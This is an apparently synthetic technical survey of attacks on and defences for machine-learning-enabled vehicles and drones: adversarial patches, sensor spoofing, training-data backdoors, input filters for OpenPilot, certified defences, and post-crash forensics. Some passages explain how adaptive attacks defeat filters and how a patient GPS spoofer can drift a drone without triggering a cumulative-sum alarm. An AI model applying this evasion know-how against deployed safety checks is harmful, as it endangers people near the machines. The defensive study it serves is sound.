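# Input sanitisation and connectivity-based defences for machine-learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, and the limits of prevention

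## Learned controllers, the ways to attack them, and the questions a crash raises

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, a drone or a power plant, is a machine in which software reads sensors and moves physical parts. *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (Olowononi, Rawat and Liu, 2021) distinguishes these systems from other networked devices by their control action, in which sensor measurements feed back into commands to actuators such as motors, valves and brakes. A failure can therefore injure people and wreck equipment, whereas a failure in an office network mostly causes loss of data and money.

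In a learned controller, a trained model provides the perception or decisions that the machine acts on. Attackers can mislead the model, and engineers have built defences that filter its inputs or that protect and use the machine's network links. Some machines will still crash, and investigators must then use the surviving evidence to establish whether the model caused the crash and whether an attacker was responsible.

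### One camera frame, from lens to motor

A four-rotor drone that follows a ground vehicle has a flight controller, a small computer that connects the camera, GPS receiver and motion sensors to the motors. The controller runs an autopilot program, often the open-source PX4 or ArduPilot.

The camera records a frame, and a capture module publishes it as a message that other modules can read. One of these modules is the learned model, typically a neural network for images, which outputs a category such as "target" or "no target". Some machines chain several models. *Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023) sketches a filming drone in which a general object detector first draws a box around each person in the frame, and a second network then classifies the contents of each box.

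Planning code turns the model's output into a manoeuvre, such as closing in, turning or hovering. The low-level controller, which uses no machine learning, converts the manoeuvre into a desired tilt and rotation. It compares these with readings from the motion sensors, which can arrive 240 times a second, and sets the power of each motor. A car's software follows the same steps but controls steering and brakes instead of rotors.

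*FIRA*, a 2026 paper by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues on investigating drone crashes, traces one such path in a simulated flight. The path has eight steps from camera to motors, and the model is the fourth. The drone's version of PX4 has 413 modules, 131 of which were active during the flight. Most of them exchange messages indirectly. One module posts to a named topic and others read from it, so a module's code alone does not show which module's output it acted on.

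Only the last stage of this chain drives the motors, but if the model labels a wall as open air, the drone can hit the wall even when every later module works as designed. The connections between components can also fail. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to machine-learning products with millions of users. They found that weaknesses often lay in the programmed logic that combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate did not remove them.

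### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can start by altering the scene that the machine sees. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern placed in the scene that makes a vision model err by exploiting a flaw in the network; the usual example is a sticker on a road sign. A cruder method is simply to show the model a convincing picture of something that is not there. Evtimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers projected pictures of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road, and the car stopped or left its lane.

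Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical or radio signal. For example, a counterfeit GPS signal gives the receiver a wrong position, which every downstream module then uses in otherwise correct computations.

Attackers can jam the network, or intercept and alter messages between the drone and its ground station. Olowononi and colleagues regard the wireless path between sensors and actuators as one of the main reasons these systems are so exposed. Attackers who get code onto the machine itself can reprogram the controller or replace the model. They can also rewrite the log files, which damages the evidence.

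The remaining target is the training data, which an attacker can poison, or corrupt, so that the model learns a wrong behaviour. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model can still pass ordinary tests. If a model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed after delivery, the attacker has to poison the data before delivery. With online learning, the software keeps updating the weights from data collected during operation, so the attacker can also act after delivery. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, a distance sensor labelled a drone's camera frames as safe or blocked, and the model learned from those labels in flight. The attackers put markings on objects that lay safely below the flight path. The model came to associate the marking with clear air, so it would treat an obstacle with the same marking as clear.

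*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists data poisoning alongside evasion, the usual term for attacks that mislead a finished model through its inputs. Evasion leaves the weights as the manufacturer shipped them, so an investigator's evidence is the camera frame that misled the model, which may never have been stored. Poisoning leaves evidence in the weights or in the data used to train them. If the drone learned online and then burned, the only copy of those weights may have been destroyed.

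### Filtering inputs and using links

Input sanitisation means checking, cleaning or rejecting sensor data before the model uses it. Web programmers have long done the equivalent with forms. They strip certain characters from what a visitor types because a database might otherwise execute the text as a command (an attack known as SQL injection).

A connectivity-based defence protects a machine's network links or uses them to check what the machine perceives. For example, a web browser protects its link to a bank by checking the bank's certificate before it sends a password. Checking what a machine perceives requires a second observer, such as another car with its own view of the same junction.

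Web forms are the easy case because someone can write down what a valid entry looks like. A program can check a postcode's length and characters without knowing where the visitor lives. No such rule separates valid images from invalid ones, because any grid of pixels is a well-formed image, including a photograph of an adversarial patch. Evtimov and colleagues want a car's vision module to disregard painted, printed and projected pictures of road signs, but a genuine road sign is also printed. It is genuine because a road authority put it there, which cannot be determined from the pixels.

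Filtering out printed or projected objects is also difficult in practice. The large datasets that engineers use to train object detectors do not label these objects separately from real ones, so the detectors report both. An engineer could train a second model as a filter, but Evtimov and colleagues expect that it would have adversarial inputs of its own, and they left open whether one input could defeat both models. It is also unclear what a car should do after rejecting an input, because it must keep steering at speed after it discards a frame, whereas a website can return an error message.

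Evtimov and colleagues draw all this from experience with deployed products and give no figures for how often filters fail, so their account explains why the problem is hard but cannot establish how well a particular filter works in a particular vehicle. They aim to make attacks harder rather than to achieve a perfect defence. They suggest that video offers some help, because the effect of a physical adversarial object tends to come and go from frame to frame, which a defence can treat as a warning sign. The serious test of any such defence is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that scored highly against fixed attacks.

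### Prevention, detection, recovery and forensics

Security work on these machines divides by when it acts and what it leaves behind.

| Work | When it acts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Before the attack affects the machine's behaviour | A blocked message or a rejected input |
| Detection | While the attack is under way | An alarm, with a time |
| Recovery | After the alarm, while the machine is still moving | A safe state, such as a landing or a switch to a simpler controller |
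| Forensics | After the incident | A finding about the cause, with evidence that others can check |

According to Olowononi and colleagues, the field traditionally tried to keep intruders out with cryptography and access control, and most research went into detection. They argue for resilience, meaning that a system stays functional during an attack. This is close to recovery, but it also includes designs that withstand an attack without any alarm.

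Forensics has requirements that the other three lack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish it from auditing, which comes before deployment, and from monitoring, which runs throughout. A forensic finding has to survive a challenge in court or before a regulator. An investigator who relies on logs that operators kept to run the system must also show who held them and that nobody altered them.

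Dehghantanha and Homayoun mainly argue that access limits what an investigator can conclude. An investigator who has the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced the model (white-box access, in their terms) can look for a backdoor directly. One who has logs and settings but no weights can produce a partial reconstruction and a probable cause. Inputs and outputs alone support only low-confidence conclusions. Usage of these terms varies across the field. For Schneider and Breitinger, white-box access means having the source code, and a compiled model whose memory an investigator can observe counts as a grey box. For a crashed vehicle, white-box analysis is best understood as testing the model with full access to its weights, structure and code.

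The worked example in Dehghantanha and Homayoun is a financial assistant that is still running when the investigators arrive. A drone crash can be harder to investigate than even the worst of their cases. In that case, an investigator has access only to inputs and outputs but can still send the system new inputs, which is impossible if the drone is wrecked at the bottom of a lake.

Huang and colleagues claim that defences based on connectivity or input sanitisation "fundamentally cannot provide post-mortem analysis" after a learned model has caused a machine to fail. They cite one work for each type of defence. To complement these defences with forensic analysis, they offer their own technique, which sends model updates and flight data to the ground during the mission.

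### Six questions after a crash

Whether that claim is right depends on the questions a post-mortem has to answer. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) offered what they described as the first working definition of the field and listed five questions: what sequence of events and conditions led to the failure, whether it resulted from malicious actions, who is responsible, whether anyone could have prevented it, and where it took place. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) reduced the matter to two questions, both in its title: did the AI system do it, and why? More specific questions are useful when investigating a crashed vehicle.

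1. What happened physically? The answer is a timeline of position, speed, tilt and motor power up to the impact. Radar, witnesses' video and wreckage can supply part of it when the machine's own recording is gone.
2. Which component issued the fatal command? In a trivial sense it is always the module that drives the motors. The useful answer is the module where the dangerous manoeuvre originated, and to find it an investigator needs timestamped messages from along the chain.
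3. Did the model err? A model can be part of the chain and still be right, since wind or a drained battery can bring down a drone whose model gave correct commands. To test the model, an investigator needs the frame, the output and the weights in force at that moment. After online learning, the copy that stayed on the ground before take-off is the wrong model to test.
4. Did someone cause the error? Models also fail without help. Baggili and Behzadan mention unrepresentative training data, badly specified objectives and even memory bits that cosmic rays have flipped.
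5. When and how did it happen? The fault may date from training, from a software update, from a few minutes of learning in flight or from the single frame before the crash. An investigator who cannot tell these apart has not found the root cause, the earliest event or defect without which the accident would not have happened.
6. Which other machines share the fault? Poisoned weights from the factory concern every vehicle that carries them. A behaviour that one drone acquired in one flight may concern that drone alone, unless the fleet shares its updates. Baggili and Behzadan's list has no counterpart to this question, though for a manufacturer with a recall to decide on it is probably the most urgent.

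Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An investigator may have a complete timeline of the fall but know nothing about the model, or may find a backdoor in the weights that played no part in the crash.

It can be hard to tell whether someone caused the error, even with the machine in hand, as an experiment by Schneider and Breitinger illustrates. They imagined a filming drone that an attacker had retrained to recognise one football player by shirt number and drop on her. They trained tampered and untampered versions of its image network, ran match footage through both, and looked for internal features that responded consistently to the suspicious number. When the drone's legitimate task was only to find the referee, only the tampered networks had such features, so looking at the images that activated each feature was enough to reveal the tampering. When the legitimate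 task involved telling shirt numbers apart, both versions had such features. The tampered networks had more, but an investigator could see that only by comparing them with a clean reference network, which is rarely available. The procedure also requires images related to the incident and a person to judge them. Schneider and Breitinger warn that answers in this field may not be a plain yes or no and that the evidence may be only circumstantial.

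To establish when the fault arose, investigators need even older material. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that an AI system leaves from data collection to deployment. Saved training checkpoints, access logs of the servers that held the data, backups and version histories can all help date the fault. Much of this material is with the manufacturer or its suppliers, not at the crash site. Staeves and colleagues report that there is not yet an established method for analysing many of the traces that investigators do find.

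## Filtering camera images in a driver-assistance system

OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai, keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. It runs on a small device with a camera, which owners connect to their cars, and it supports more than 300 vehicle models. Because the code is public, researchers can test the same software that people drive with.

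A single neural network called Supercombo uses the camera images to estimate the lane lines, the distance to the car in front (the lead car) and a path to follow. The cruise control uses the estimated distance to set the speed. If Supercombo overestimates the distance, the car may keep its speed or accelerate when it should brake. An image filter would sit between the camera and Supercombo.

Cheng Chen of Louisiana State University is the first author of two studies on protecting OpenPilot. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the errors that remain after attacked images are filtered. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counts collisions but tests no filters.

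### How the filters work

The simplest filters remove fine detail to try to remove the attack with it. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, so an isolated odd pixel disappears while the outline of a car stays fairly sharp. Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to a coarser scale. JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks and removes the finest variation within each. Randomisation resizes the image by a random amount, pads its edges or adds noise, so an attacker cannot predict exactly which values will reach the model.

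Gradient smoothing targets patches more directly. A gradient in an image is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, and many adversarial patches are dense with abrupt changes. The filter flattens regions where these changes cluster. Lettering and foliage have abrupt changes too, so the filter can damage parts of the scene that matter.

Masking filters use a second neural network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. PatchZero then blanks those pixels. Segment and Complete first extends the marked area to a full patch shape, because the network may find only part of the patch, and then blanks it. In both cases the driving model loses whatever was in the blanked area.

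The most elaborate filters regenerate the image with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into plausible pictures in small steps. DiffPIR, the version that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, alternates between making the image more like the generator's training pictures and pulling it back towards the camera's image, so that it still shows the same road. The attacker's changes should fade over several rounds because they look unlike anything in the training pictures.

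### Effects on the distance estimate

Chen, Wang and colleagues altered the pixels covering the lead car in each frame of recorded drives, then compared Supercombo's distance estimates on the altered and original frames. Random noise changed the average estimate by at most 0.3 m. Auto-PGD, an attack that adjusts the pixels in many small steps to increase the model's error, added 34 m on average when the lead car was within 20 m. It added only about 8 m at longer range, probably because a distant car fills fewer pixels.

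The table gives the average error under Auto-PGD. A plus sign means that the lead car appeared farther away than in the original frame.

| Filter | Lead car within 20 m | Lead car at 60–80 m | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.45 m | +8.49 m | none |
| Bit-depth reduction | +28.87 m | +0.94 m | about 20 ms |
| Median blurring | +25.57 m | +2.20 m | about 20 ms |
| Randomisation | +5.04 m | −21.25 m | about 20 ms |
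| Diffusion repair | +4.98 m | −3.77 m | 1–2 s |

Blurring and bit-depth reduction leave most of the error in place at close range, where it is most dangerous. Randomisation appears to do much better, but most of the error that remains seems to come from the filter itself, which makes near cars appear farther away and far cars nearer. On frames with harmless random noise, which needed no repair, the average error after randomisation was +4.51 m for near cars and −24.18 m for far ones, almost the same as under Auto-PGD. With this filter, OpenPilot could brake for a car 70 m ahead as if it were 50 m ahead.

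Diffusion repair distorts the estimates less, but it is far too slow. At 50 mph, a car travels 22 to 45 m while DiffPIR repairs one image. Chen, Wang and colleagues call this delay unacceptable and note that DiffPIR was not designed for real-time use. They also retrained the model on attacked images, which adds no delay. Retraining cut the close-range error under Auto-PGD to 5.84 m, but the retrained model underestimated some long distances by an average of 43 m.

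All of these figures are averages of signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. The average can be small even when the errors in individual frames are large.

The same study tested filters on stop-sign detection with YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. Under random noise, blurring raised the detection score (mean average precision, out of 100) from 70 to 95. Against RP2, an attack that imitates stickers on the sign, blurring raised the score only from 89.0 to 89.5, while diffusion repair raised it to 93.7. The RP2 results are more relevant to real roads, where an attacker can put a sticker on a sign but usually cannot alter pixel values inside the camera.

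### Effects on collisions

A distance error matters only if it makes the car hit something. Chen, Wang and colleagues could not test this because they worked with recorded video, in which the car cannot respond. Chen, Xiao and colleagues instead connected OpenPilot to a driving simulator. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six situations, including one in which the lead car braked to a stop and one in which another car cut in.

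To emulate the patches, they changed the network's output by amounts taken from earlier patch experiments. The distance attack added 10 m to the lead car's estimated distance once the car was within 80 m, and 38 m once it was within 20 m. The steering attack shifted the curvature of the planned path by 3%. Without a safety intervention, every attacked run ended in an accident.

The table gives the share of accidents that each intervention prevented when it acted alone.

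| Intervention | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Automatic braking, corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Driver, 2.5 s reaction time | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Learned fallback | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

Automatic braking divides the distance to the lead car by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes when that time gets too short. In the distance attack, it prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but fewer than a fifth when it used the corrupted distance, which made its time to collision wrong. Drivers also have an independent view of the road, but they react late. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues shortened the reaction time to one second, drivers prevented 78% of accidents in the steering attack and 53% in the distance attack.

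The learned fallback is a small neural network that computes throttle and steering from the car's speed, its distance to the lead car, its lane position and its recent commands. It takes over when its commands have differed too much from OpenPilot's for too long. It prevented almost all forward collisions in the distance attack, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs. This is a poor result because Chen, Xiao and colleagues assumed that the fallback received uncorrupted measurements from a second sensor, and plain braking with the same measurements prevented every accident. The experiment does not show how the fallback would perform on the attacked camera alone.

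The interventions could also interfere with each other. When both attacks ran together, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but a driver with independent automatic braking and OpenPilot's limits on acceleration and braking prevented only 52%. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the automatic braking, which overrides the driver. Automatic braking cannot fully explain the drop, because a driver with the limits but no automatic braking prevented only 38%.

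OpenPilot also crashed without any attack in 12 of 120 runs. Ten of those crashes happened in the 20 runs in which the lead car braked to a stop. An investigator who finds an adversarial patch on the lead car therefore has to show that the crash would not have happened without the patch.

Neither study measured whether an image filter prevents collisions. Chen, Xiao and colleagues injected one fixed pattern of distance errors, so we cannot tell from their results whether the 5 m error that remains after diffusion repair is small enough to avoid a crash.

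### Unseen patches and adaptive attacks

The first study tested its filters against attacks that did not take them into account. An attacker who knows about a filter can treat the filter and the driving model as one larger model and search for a pattern that misleads the combined model.

Such a search normally relies on the gradient of the model's error, which measures how the error changes as each pixel changes. (This is not the brightness gradient that smoothing filters use.) Some filters make this gradient useless. For example, if a filter rounds colour values, a small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the filter's output, so the gradient cannot guide the search. The attack then fails, which makes the defence appear strong.

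In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a filter can appear to remove misleading patterns when they still exist, and that an attacker can find them by using a smooth approximation of the filter during the search. Random filters have a similar weakness, because an attacker can look for a pattern that works on average over many random draws.

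Newer filters are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters on images of scanned objects, with a patch that covered 20% of the area around each object. Against a version of PatchZero trained on adversarial patches, ordinary attacks succeeded 4 to 9% of the time and an adaptive attack succeeded 81% of the time. Against Segment and Complete, the success rate was about 10% for ordinary attacks and 57% for an adaptive attack. Gradient smoothing let through 14 to 65% of ordinary attacks and 93% of adaptive ones, and JPEG compression stopped no adaptive attacks.

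The result for DIFFender, a diffusion filter, is harder to interpret because the adaptive attack succeeded less often (45% of cases) than one of the ordinary attacks (61%). An attacker who knows about the filter can always choose the ordinary attack, so the adaptive attack was probably weaker than it could have been. Yang and colleagues were also promoting their own defence, which moves the camera to gather more views, so they had less reason to strengthen the rival filters than to attack them. Even so, their defence let through 29% of adaptive attacks.

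A filter can fail against a patch that looks unfamiliar, even if the attacker has not adapted to the filter. Yang and colleagues also tested a vehicle detector in the CARLA driving simulator. A noisy-looking patch cut the detector's average precision from 81% to 28%, and the trained version of PatchZero restored it to 76%. Against a patch that looked like natural camouflage, the same filter raised average precision only from 39% to 41%. The masking network had learned what certain patches look like, and an attacker can use one that looks different.

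Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured this gap for detectors that only raise an alarm. They placed ten known patches on ordinary photographs, trained a detector on one patch at a time, and tested it on that patch and the other nine. The best detectors identified about 99% of images correctly when tested on the patch they were trained on. On unseen patches, the combination they recommend averaged 80% on one set of photographs and 77% on the other, and visual noise lowered these figures by another 5 to 6 percentage points. They warn that the near-perfect scores can create "a false sense of security".

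Training on a single patch made the test harder, since a manufacturer would presumably train on many. But the patches were fixed and nobody designed them to evade the detectors, which made it easier. An attacker can also change the pattern while driving. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, mounted a display on the back of a simulated car and adjusted its pattern as the autonomous car behind reacted. They diverted that car to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 routes.

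### Certified patch defences

Certified defences counter adaptive attackers by proving that no patch up to a certain size can change the model's answer. One of them, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image in two rounds.

The designer chooses a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks such that any patch of that size, wherever it appears in the image, lies entirely under at least one mask. The model classifies the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, the defence accepts that answer. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask that gave a minority answer, adds every other mask in turn, and has the model classify the image again. It accepts the minority answer only if that answer never changes. If no minority answer passes this test, the defence accepts the majority answer.

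The guarantee holds for any image that the model classifies correctly under every possible pair of masks when no patch is present. It holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works. When an attacker adds a patch to such an image, one of the masks hides it completely and gives the correct answer, so the answers can never all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority answer fails the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct answer is in the minority, it passes, because adding a second mask does not change it.

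Masking increases computing time and reduces accuracy. With 36 masks, a camera at 20 frames a second would require at least 720 model runs a second instead of 20, and more whenever the predictions disagree. Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the scene, so fewer images meet the condition for the guarantee.

A further difficulty for OpenPilot is that the proof concerns a category, such as "stop sign", whereas cruise control needs a distance, which can vary slightly from mask to mask without being wrong. The attacks on Supercombo also altered the region of the image containing the lead car, and a mask large enough to cover all of it would hide the car from the model. Certified defences are thus better suited to small stickers on road signs than to a patterned panel across the back of a truck.

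### Checking the manoeuvre instead of the image

A safeguard can also check the model's proposed action instead of altering the image. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents such a safeguard for driving models that take images and text as input and output a manoeuvre.

GuardAD first detects the surrounding road users and turns their positions and movements into true-or-false statements, such as "a bicycle is approaching from the front". Written rules connect these statements to permitted manoeuvres. For example, if a bicycle is approaching, the car may only slow down or stop. GuardAD also weighs evidence from the previous four time steps, so it can respond to developing hazards. If the proposed manoeuvre breaks a rule, GuardAD describes the conflict in words and prompts the driving model for a new answer.

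Zhang and colleagues tested GuardAD on a benchmark of accident scenes, where a language model judged whether each answer would lead to an accident. GuardAD lowered the accident rate of one driving model, DriveLM, from 64% to 36%. A cruder version that forced a cautious manoeuvre after each violation lowered the rate to 29%, but DriveLM then did worse at the driving task. Three attacks raised the accident rate to between 81 and 83% without GuardAD and to between 51 and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues do not describe any of the three attacks as tailored to GuardAD.

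The attack results need replication before anyone relies on them. The paper lists 15 accident rates under attack, covering DriveLM alone and with each of four safeguards. Each differs from the matching rate without attack by a whole number of percentage points, which would be very unlikely if the averages had been measured separately. The text also gives GuardAD's average improvement under attack as 23 points, but the listed rates imply about 31.

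GuardAD also depends on correct perception. If a patch hides a cyclist from the detector, GuardAD's rules about cyclists are not triggered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors can carry through to the final decision. Decisions are also slow. On a large server, DriveLM took 1.36 seconds per decision alone and 1.77 seconds with GuardAD. A car at 50 mph travels about 40 m in 1.77 seconds.

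### False alarms at 20 frames a second

A filter that raises alarms must also avoid false ones on ordinary roads. A camera at 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 72 false alarms an hour, or one every 50 seconds on average. Braking at each alarm would endanger the traffic behind, and if the car only warns the driver, the driver will soon ignore the warnings.

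An obvious remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, the probability of two false alarms in a row would be 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the probability of three would be one in a billion. Waiting for a third alarm adds a delay of 100 milliseconds after the first, in which a car at 50 mph travels a little over 2 m.

But consecutive frames are not independent, because they are only 50 milliseconds apart and show nearly the same scene. A billboard that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. Suppose that after any false alarm there is a 90% chance of another in the following frame, while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. The 72 false alarms an hour then arrive in about seven bursts averaging ten frames each, and most bursts are long enough to pass the test.

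| Alarms required in a row | False warnings if frames are independent | False warnings with 90% repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 an hour | 7.2 an hour |
| 2 | one in 14 hours | 6.5 an hour |
| 3 | one in about 19 months of continuous driving | 5.8 an hour |

The 90% is an illustration, and the real figure depends on the filter and the road. But it shows why engineers cannot use a test on separate photographs, such as Kumar and Agarwal's, to predict how often a driver would get a false warning. They need long stretches of ordinary driving video, and they should count warnings per hour instead of errors per image. Kumar and Agarwal's accuracy figures also combine false alarms with missed patches, which have very different consequences on a road.

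The learned fallback in Chen, Xiao and colleagues' study uses a more flexible rule. At each step it updates a running total *S*:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *d* − *b*)

Here *d* is the difference between the fallback's command and OpenPilot's, and *b* is an allowance for ordinary disagreement. The fallback takes over when *S* exceeds a threshold. The effect of a brief disagreement on *S* fades, while a lasting one accumulates even if a few steps in between look normal. But a harmless disagreement that lasts long enough will also trigger the fallback. Only evidence that does not share the camera's errors, such as a reading from a different kind of sensor, can prevent this.

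### What the filter leaves for an investigator

A filter changes the camera's image before the model receives it. Unless the system stores the original frame, usually only the cleaned image or a timestamped alarm remains.

The cleaned image is poor evidence of an attack, because the filter is meant to remove the attack from it. Many different originals produce the same blurred or rounded image, so nobody can recover the original from it. A masking filter keeps the location of the suspected patch but deletes its contents. Diffusion repair is worse, because the generator may fill the area with plausible details that were never on the road.

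Given the false-alarm rates above, one alarm shortly before a crash is weak evidence of an attack. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that there was no attack, since the detector often misses unfamiliar and adaptive patches. GuardAD could provide more useful evidence if it stored its statements and rules. An investigator could then see that it had detected no cyclist, but would still need the original frame to find out why.

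Huang and colleagues' claim that input sanitisation cannot support a post-mortem is therefore right about the filter's own output, but a manufacturer can add a recorder. To replay the decision, an investigator would need the original frame, the model's weights, the filter's version and settings, and any random numbers the filter drew. The replay could show that the model erred on that frame and that the filter failed to prevent the error, but not who put the patch there. It would also reveal little about a backdoor from poisoned training data unless the investigator knew what trigger to look for.

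Storage limits how much video a recorder can keep. An uncompressed two-megapixel colour image takes about 6 megabytes, so 20 frames a second would fill 432 gigabytes in an hour. The recorder could hold only the most recent seconds and save them when triggered. If the filter's alarm is the only trigger, however, the recorder will miss every attack that the filter misses, so hard braking and impact should trigger it too. The recorder could also compress the video, but lossy compression is itself one of the filters described above. Large patches would probably survive it, as they mostly did in Yang and colleagues' JPEG tests. Compression could remove a faint change to the pixels, however, and the model might then not repeat its error when the video is replayed.

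## Checking a drone's sensors against each other and against physics

The image filters for OpenPilot could use only the camera's pixels, but a drone usually carries several sensors whose readings overlap. If the GPS position jumps by 50 m and the accelerometers measure no matching acceleration, at least one of the sensors is wrong, and software can detect the conflict without any knowledge of the attack.

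Huang and colleagues cite *Enhancing Drone Security Through Multi-Sensor Anomaly Detection and Machine Learning* (Alzahrani, 2024) as their one example of input sanitisation. As its title indicates, the work uses machine learning in the defence, to find anomalies in the readings of several sensors. Such a detector could run on a drone that flies entirely on conventional code, and if the drone does have a learned controller, the detector does not examine its decisions. The detector counts as input sanitisation only if the software blocks the readings it flags, because the controller would go on using them if the software only warned the operator.

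### The flights that detectors learn from

Besides learned detectors, engineers can use hand-written rules or a physical model of the aircraft. *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* argues for learned detectors because rules work poorly when attack patterns change and physical models need a precise description of the aircraft. But a learned detector depends on the flights it was trained on, and recordings of real attacks are scarce, partly because researchers cannot freely broadcast false GPS signals outdoors.

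Whelan, Sangarapillai and colleagues recorded such attacks inside a shielded research facility for *UAV Attack Dataset*. A signal generator supplied a "true" position in Shanghai to a four-rotor drone running PX4, and a second transmitter then broadcast one fixed false position, whose published coordinates are near Hangzhou, more than 100 km away. A simple rule rejecting any 100 km jump between two readings would catch this attack, so a high score on these recordings is weak evidence that a detector would catch a subtle one. The dataset also contains simulated attacks, but Whelan and colleagues call these less accurate and recommend the live recordings.

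Other datasets fill some of the gaps. Sadeghpour's *Drone Sensor Fusion Dataset* simulates an attacker who makes small, coordinated changes to the GPS and motion-sensor data so that the drone drifts off course. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) collects 1,396 real flights of PX4 drones, with no artificial faults. Some flights are normal, and others have anomalies in the position estimate, the altitude, or the mechanical and electrical parts. The flights are useful for measuring false alarms, but they total only about 52 hours. A detector with one false alarm in ten hours would produce about five on the whole collection, too few to measure the rate precisely.

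### Predicting the next reading

A physics-based check needs no examples of attacks. It relies on the physical limits on how a drone can move. Given its current speed, tilt and motor power, a drone can reach only a small range of positions in the next tenth of a second.

The check has three steps, which the software repeats for every reading:

1. A motion model takes the last estimate of the drone's state and the commands sent to the motors, and predicts what the sensor will report next.
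2. The software subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual, *r*.
3. It updates the same kind of running total as the learned fallback for OpenPilot, *S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *b*), and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold.

This is a cumulative-sum test, in which the allowance *b* covers ordinary noise and the errors of the motion model. The table shows how it behaves with ten GPS readings a second, an allowance of 0.5 m and a threshold of 2 m.

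| Residual | Effect on *S* | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m in a single reading | Jumps to 2.5 m | At once |
| 0.8 m for three readings (a gust), then 0.2 m | Rises to 0.9 m, back to zero after three more readings | None |
| 0.7 m in every reading | Rises by 0.2 m per reading | After 1.1 seconds |
| 0.5 m in every reading | Stays at zero | Never |

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built a check of this kind for complete vehicles. They fitted equations, which they called control invariants, to describe how a vehicle and its control program normally respond together, then inserted the check into the control program. They applied it to eleven vehicles, including four-rotor and six-rotor drones and ground rovers. It could detect false sensor readings, false signals to the motors and altered controller settings.

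Choi, Lee and colleagues used linear equations, which suit a drone that is hovering or flying gently. In a steep turn, the relation between tilt and movement is nonlinear, so a linear model makes larger errors and the allowance for error has to be wider. They also added up errors within fixed time windows, and an attacker can exploit the reset at the end of each window. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) instead uses nonlinear equations of motion and the cumulative-sum test.

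*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares commands instead of sensor readings. A second controller, which depends less on the sensors, runs beside the normal one and takes over under attack. Vehicles using PID-Piper completed 83% of the missions in which they were attacked. This is the best-known figure from this line of work, but it is not a detection rate, so it does not show whether PID-Piper detects more attacks than SAVIOR.

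### How far a drone can drift without an alarm

The last row of the table is a gap that an attacker can use. Suppose that a hovering drone estimates its position from GPS alone. At each reading, the software moves its estimate part of the way towards the reported position:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × *r*

The gain *K* sets how far each reading moves the estimate. With a gain of 0.2, the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the reading. If the false signal always stays 0.5 m ahead of the estimate, *S* never rises. Each reading moves the estimate by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 m, so at ten readings per second it moves 1 m per second. After a minute the estimate is 60 m off, with no alarm. An autopilot trying to hover would treat the apparent movement as wind and fly the other way.

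The alarm rule does limit the damage. As long as *S* stays at or below the threshold *h*, the residuals of *n* readings can add up to at most *nb* + *h*, so the estimate can move by at most *K*(*nb* + *h*). Over one minute, or 600 readings, this gives 0.2 × (600 × 0.5 + 2) = 60.4 m. The allowance *b* contributes 60 m of this and the threshold only 0.4 m. Lowering the threshold would therefore barely hinder a patient attacker, and it would cause more false alarms.

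A better motion model has smaller errors, so the engineer can reduce the allowance and trust the prediction more by reducing the gain. Adding a sensor that measures ground speed, such as a downward-facing camera, limits the drift more directly.

| Estimator | Largest drift without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Gain 0.2, allowance 0.5 m | 1 m/s |
| Better motion model: gain 0.1, allowance 0.25 m | 0.25 m/s |
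| First estimator plus a speed sensor that may disagree by 0.1 m/s | About 0.1 m/s |

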